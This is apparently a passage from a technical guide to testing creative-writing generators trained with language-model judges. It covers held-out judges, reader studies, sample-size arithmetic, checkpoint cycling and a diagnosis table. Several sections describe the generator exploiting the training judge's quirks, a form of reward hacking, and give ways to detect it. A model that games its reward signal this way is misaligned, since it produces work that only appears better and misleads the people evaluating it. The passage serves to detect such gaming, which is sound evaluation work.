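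This method needs no answer key, so researchers could use it for fiction unchanged. WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, though, and the experiments don't report results for stories separately. The rewards still come from a frozen language model. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, picked the same criticism as best for 89.5% of 200 prompts, which rules out a quirk of one model but not a preference that both share. The students' verdicts are better evidence that the texts improved, though three rounds may be too few for the generator to reach the point where the score and true quality diverge.

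## Testing whether the training worked

Testing a run requires evaluators that weren't used in training, because the reward curve can't show whether the stories improved. A generator compared with its own samples always averages a 50% win rate, and a co-trained judge's scale shifts as it learns. An average reward of 0.4 at both step 200 and step 1,000 could mean that the generator improved as fast as the judge's scoring became stricter, or that neither changed. A frozen judge keeps its scale, but its scores can rise because the generator exploits its flaws.

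### Five tests

1. Have a frozen judge from another model family compare the trained generator's stories with the starting model's, in both orders and on prompts kept out of training. If the training judge reports a large gain and the new judge finds none, the generator has probably learned the training judge's quirks. This test misses preferences that both judges share.
2. Show such pairs to human readers who don't know where the stories came from, and ask which is better and why. Readers can catch faults that language models overlook. Because each reader sees only a few stories, though, they may not notice that the generator keeps reusing one ending. Asking which text a human wrote is a different question, and there too the evaluators can differ, since RAL's gain in fooling rate was much clearer with language models than with scientists.
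3. Save the generator every few hundred steps and compare old versions with new ones. This detects stalling and cycling, but misses faults that every version has.
4. Compare variety at equal quality. Lower the starting model's sampling temperature, or raise the trained generator's, until both win equally often against the same reference stories, then count how many kinds of story each writes. This detects gains that come only from narrowing the output. It fails if no temperature makes the two equally good, or if the measure of quality is wrong.
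5. Read the 50 or so stories that the training judge scores highest, next to a random sample. A feature common only among the top stories, such as an ominous tone, may be an exploit. To check, remove it from some stories, add it to others and score them again. This search finds only what someone notices.

Comparing saved versions gives a table like this one, with invented numbers. Each cell shows how often the version in the row beats the version in the column.

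| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 62% | – | – |
| Step 400 | 66% | 57% | – |
| Step 600 | 63% | 43% | 58% |

The version from step 600 loses to the one from step 200, even though each version beats the one before it. This points to cycling, which researchers would miss if they compared only neighbouring versions. In a stalled run, the later versions would all win about half their comparisons with each other. Researchers can also save copies of the co-trained judge during training and have each copy score the same set of old stories. If the copy from step 200 gives lower scores to dream endings and the copy from step 600 doesn't, the judge has lost something it learned earlier in training.

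### How many comparisons

If a generator wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. Near a win rate of 50%, a margin of 5 points requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

This is too few to detect a true win rate of 55% reliably. About half of such tests would measure less than 55%, and their margins would then include 50%. Detecting the difference in 80% of tests (80% power) takes

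$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 190 comparisons, but detecting one of 52% takes about 4,900. Filling the six cells of the table above with 780 comparisons each would take about 4,700, so a frozen judge has to make most of those comparisons. Human readers can then check the most important cell, usually the final version against the starting model.

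These numbers assume independent comparisons. Suppose researchers collect 800 comparisons from 40 prompts, 20 for each. If the trained generator happens to have a good idea for the library book, it may win most of those 20, which reveals a lot about that prompt and little about the other 39. With $m$ comparisons per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, Miller's correction multiplies the variance by

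$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 800 comparisons are equivalent to only about 276 independent ones. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error. Adding new prompts therefore helps more than adding stories for existing prompts. In his example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but collecting more can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

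Verdicts on the same pair are correlated too. In the reader test by Fein and colleagues, 10 to 13 people compared each pair, and the judge's favourites won 56.4% of the time. Assuming about 460 verdicts on 40 pairs, the margin of error would be 4.5 points if the verdicts were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same pair, it would be 6.5 points, and the confidence interval would just include 50%. Verdicts by the same reader can also be correlated, so *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) corrects for this in its analysis of 10,920 verdicts.

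Researchers can get more from a small test by testing two generators against the same reference stories and subtracting their results prompt by prompt. When the results have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. They should keep the sampling temperature unchanged. Miller warns that lowering it to reduce noise changes the model under test and can even increase the variance between questions.

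### Agreement between language models and readers

A judge that often disagrees with readers makes real differences between generators look smaller. Suppose a judge agrees with readers on 60% of pairs and its errors are random. A true win rate of 55% appears as 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 51%, and detecting this smaller difference takes about 19,600 comparisons instead of the 780 needed at 55%. If the errors consistently favour one generator, adding comparisons does not remove the bias.

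Agreement of 60% is realistic. In *Beyond Correctness*, 14 general-purpose language models matched the preferences of trained annotators on 53.9% of pairs on average. The best reached 68.7% on the English pairs. A small judge trained to reason before giving its verdict reached 81.8%, so the preferences were predictable to some extent. One judge's accuracy ranged from 18.2% on Chinese poems to 61.5% on Chinese role-play. Most scores for Chinese poems are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs, so chance may explain much of that range. Researchers should still measure agreement on the kind of text they plan to test.

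Choosing a judge from another model family doesn't remove a general preference for machine prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked 115 people, mostly not specialists, and a Llama model to rate 100 human and 100 machine-written stories from 1 to 5. The people gave the human and machine-written stories similar scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27, while Llama gave them 4.90 and 5.00. Llama rated the machine-written stories higher on all 11 qualities, though none of those stories came from a Llama model.

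Tutone and colleagues also compared the rankings of the human stories using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the averages were noisy, which would lower the correlation with any judge. The study used only one judge model. Automatic measures did no better, and most of their correlations with readers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning received slightly lower ratings, so variety within a story is a poor measure of quality.

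Llama was too generous, but other judges can be too strict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a language model gave only 3 of 150 writing samples that counted as creative at least 4 for both logic and originality. Comparing pairs avoids part of this problem, because a judge that is equally generous to both stories still has to choose one. Narrower questions may also help. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a test on 200 stories in which three language models reached fair to moderate agreement with people on criteria drawn from narrative theory.

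Human readers disagree with one another too. Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers and language models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges, who did not know the source of each passage, were 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models had only a prompt, the MFA writers preferred the human passages by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers preferred the machine passages by odds of 1.8 to one. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the machine passages.

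The general readers' agreement score for the quality of prompted text was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.08 means two readers agree about 54% of the time if both choices are equally common. The general readers' average preference can still be real, but measuring it takes many readers.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the reasons readers gave in what appears to be the same contest, with 131 general readers. These readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the MFA writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar split across earlier studies, where average readers sometimes ranked machine text above even top writers' work, while literary experts ranked it below professionals'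 work. A win rate therefore reflects the judgments of a particular audience. RARO's 25% win rate on poems, for example, reflects only GPT-5's judgments. Researchers should choose the audience before the test and report each group's results separately.

### Longer stories

The creative texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* average about 3,500 tokens. Language models agreed with the human preference on 51% to 64% of pairs, with GPT-5.2 at 53%. The margin of error with 263 pairs is about 6 points, so GPT-5.2's result is consistent with guessing. Adding a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57% but barely changed the other models' results. Agreement was about as low in *Beyond Correctness*, the source of these pairs, so the additional length may not be the main difficulty.

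Whole novels are harder to evaluate. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) compared language models' scores with average ratings on the review site Goodreads. They collected 600 novels, averaging 121,000 tokens, and tested on 150 of them.

| How the model evaluated the novel | Kendall's tau with readers | Pairs of novels in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once | About 0.05 | About 53% |
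| Chapter by chapter, then averaged | Up to 0.15 | Up to about 58% |
| From a summary and excerpts | Up to 0.14 | Up to about 57% |
| From a summary and excerpts, after training on reviews | 0.28 | About 64% |

The last column converts tau into the share of correctly ordered pairs, ignoring ties. The trained judge had only 8 billion parameters. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and are now old, so current ones may do better. Yang and Jin found that repeated evaluations of a long book gave noticeably different scores, so they averaged five runs to reduce the variation. The models' evaluations also tended to focus on strengths and include little about weaknesses.

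*From Personas to Plot* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It used language models to criticise stories of 20 and 100 pages, and when the researchers checked a sample of the criticisms, they generally found them reasonable. But they checked only the problems the models had reported, so the result doesn't show how many the models missed.

Human testing becomes very expensive at this length, because readers would have to read 156,000 pages for 780 comparisons of 100-page stories. Detecting a true win rate of 70% would take only about 47 comparisons, or 9,400 pages, so a small study can detect a large improvement but not a modest one. Readers could make more comparisons if they read single chapters, but they might miss endings that don't follow from the plot and contradictions between chapters.

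### Choosing a checkpoint

When a run oscillates, it makes sense to keep the best saved version, but its test score will usually be too high. Suppose 20 saved versions are all exactly as good as the starting model, and each is compared with it 200 times independently. The standard error of each win rate is 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will win about 57% of its comparisons on average, by luck. There is also a 40% chance that at least one version will appear significantly better than the starting model.

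Choosing the version of the generator on one set of prompts and testing it on another corrects for luck. On the new prompts, a version that was only lucky wins about 50% of comparisons, while a better one keeps its real advantage. The final test also needs a different evaluator, because a version chosen for its high score from one language model may have scored well by matching that model's biases. The GAD experiments used GPT-4o both to choose the version and to produce the main result.

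If new prompts aren't available, researchers can require stronger evidence. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that corrects for all the comparisons made, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. To meet that threshold, the best version would have to win about 61% of its 200 comparisons.

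Even an accurate score for the best version is weak evidence of how well the method usually works. If the true win rate swings between 50% and 60%, another run that stops at a fixed step could end anywhere in that range. Researchers should therefore also report the final version's score, the median score of the later versions and the results of repeated runs.

### Diagnosing a run

| What the researcher sees | Likely cause | Check that confirms it | First change to try |
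|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises, but a judge from another family finds no gain | The generator exploits the training judge | Remove the suspected feature from top-scoring stories and score them again | Return to an earlier version and train the judge on the exploits with correct labels |
| Both judges find a gain, but readers don't | The judges share a preference | Compare readers' reasons with the features of the top-scoring stories | Add readers' verdicts on new stories to the judge's training data |
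| The judge is nearly always right and rewards are close to zero | The judge is too strong | Score the same stories twice and compare the noise with the differences in each group | Pause the judge's updates when its accuracy is high |
| The judge is right about half the time, on early and recent stories alike | The judge is too weak | Test it on deliberately damaged stories | Train the judge alone for a while, or use a larger one |
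| The judge detects early stories but not recent ones | The generator may have caught up with the references | Have readers compare recent stories with the references | Stop, or use better references |
| Old habits return and new versions lose to much older ones | The judge has forgotten old tricks | Have saved copies of the judge score the same old stories | Replay stories from the entire run to the judge |
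| The win rate rises while the number of kinds of story falls | A small, steady preference has narrowed the output | Compare with the starting model at equal quality | Stop dividing rewards by their standard deviation, then try a reward for variety |
| KL divergence accelerates and the text becomes unreadable | The run is diverging | Read samples from successive versions | Restart from an earlier version with a lower learning rate |
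| One version scores far above its neighbours | Luck, or a brief real peak | Test it on new prompts with a different evaluator | Fix the rule for choosing a version before the next run |
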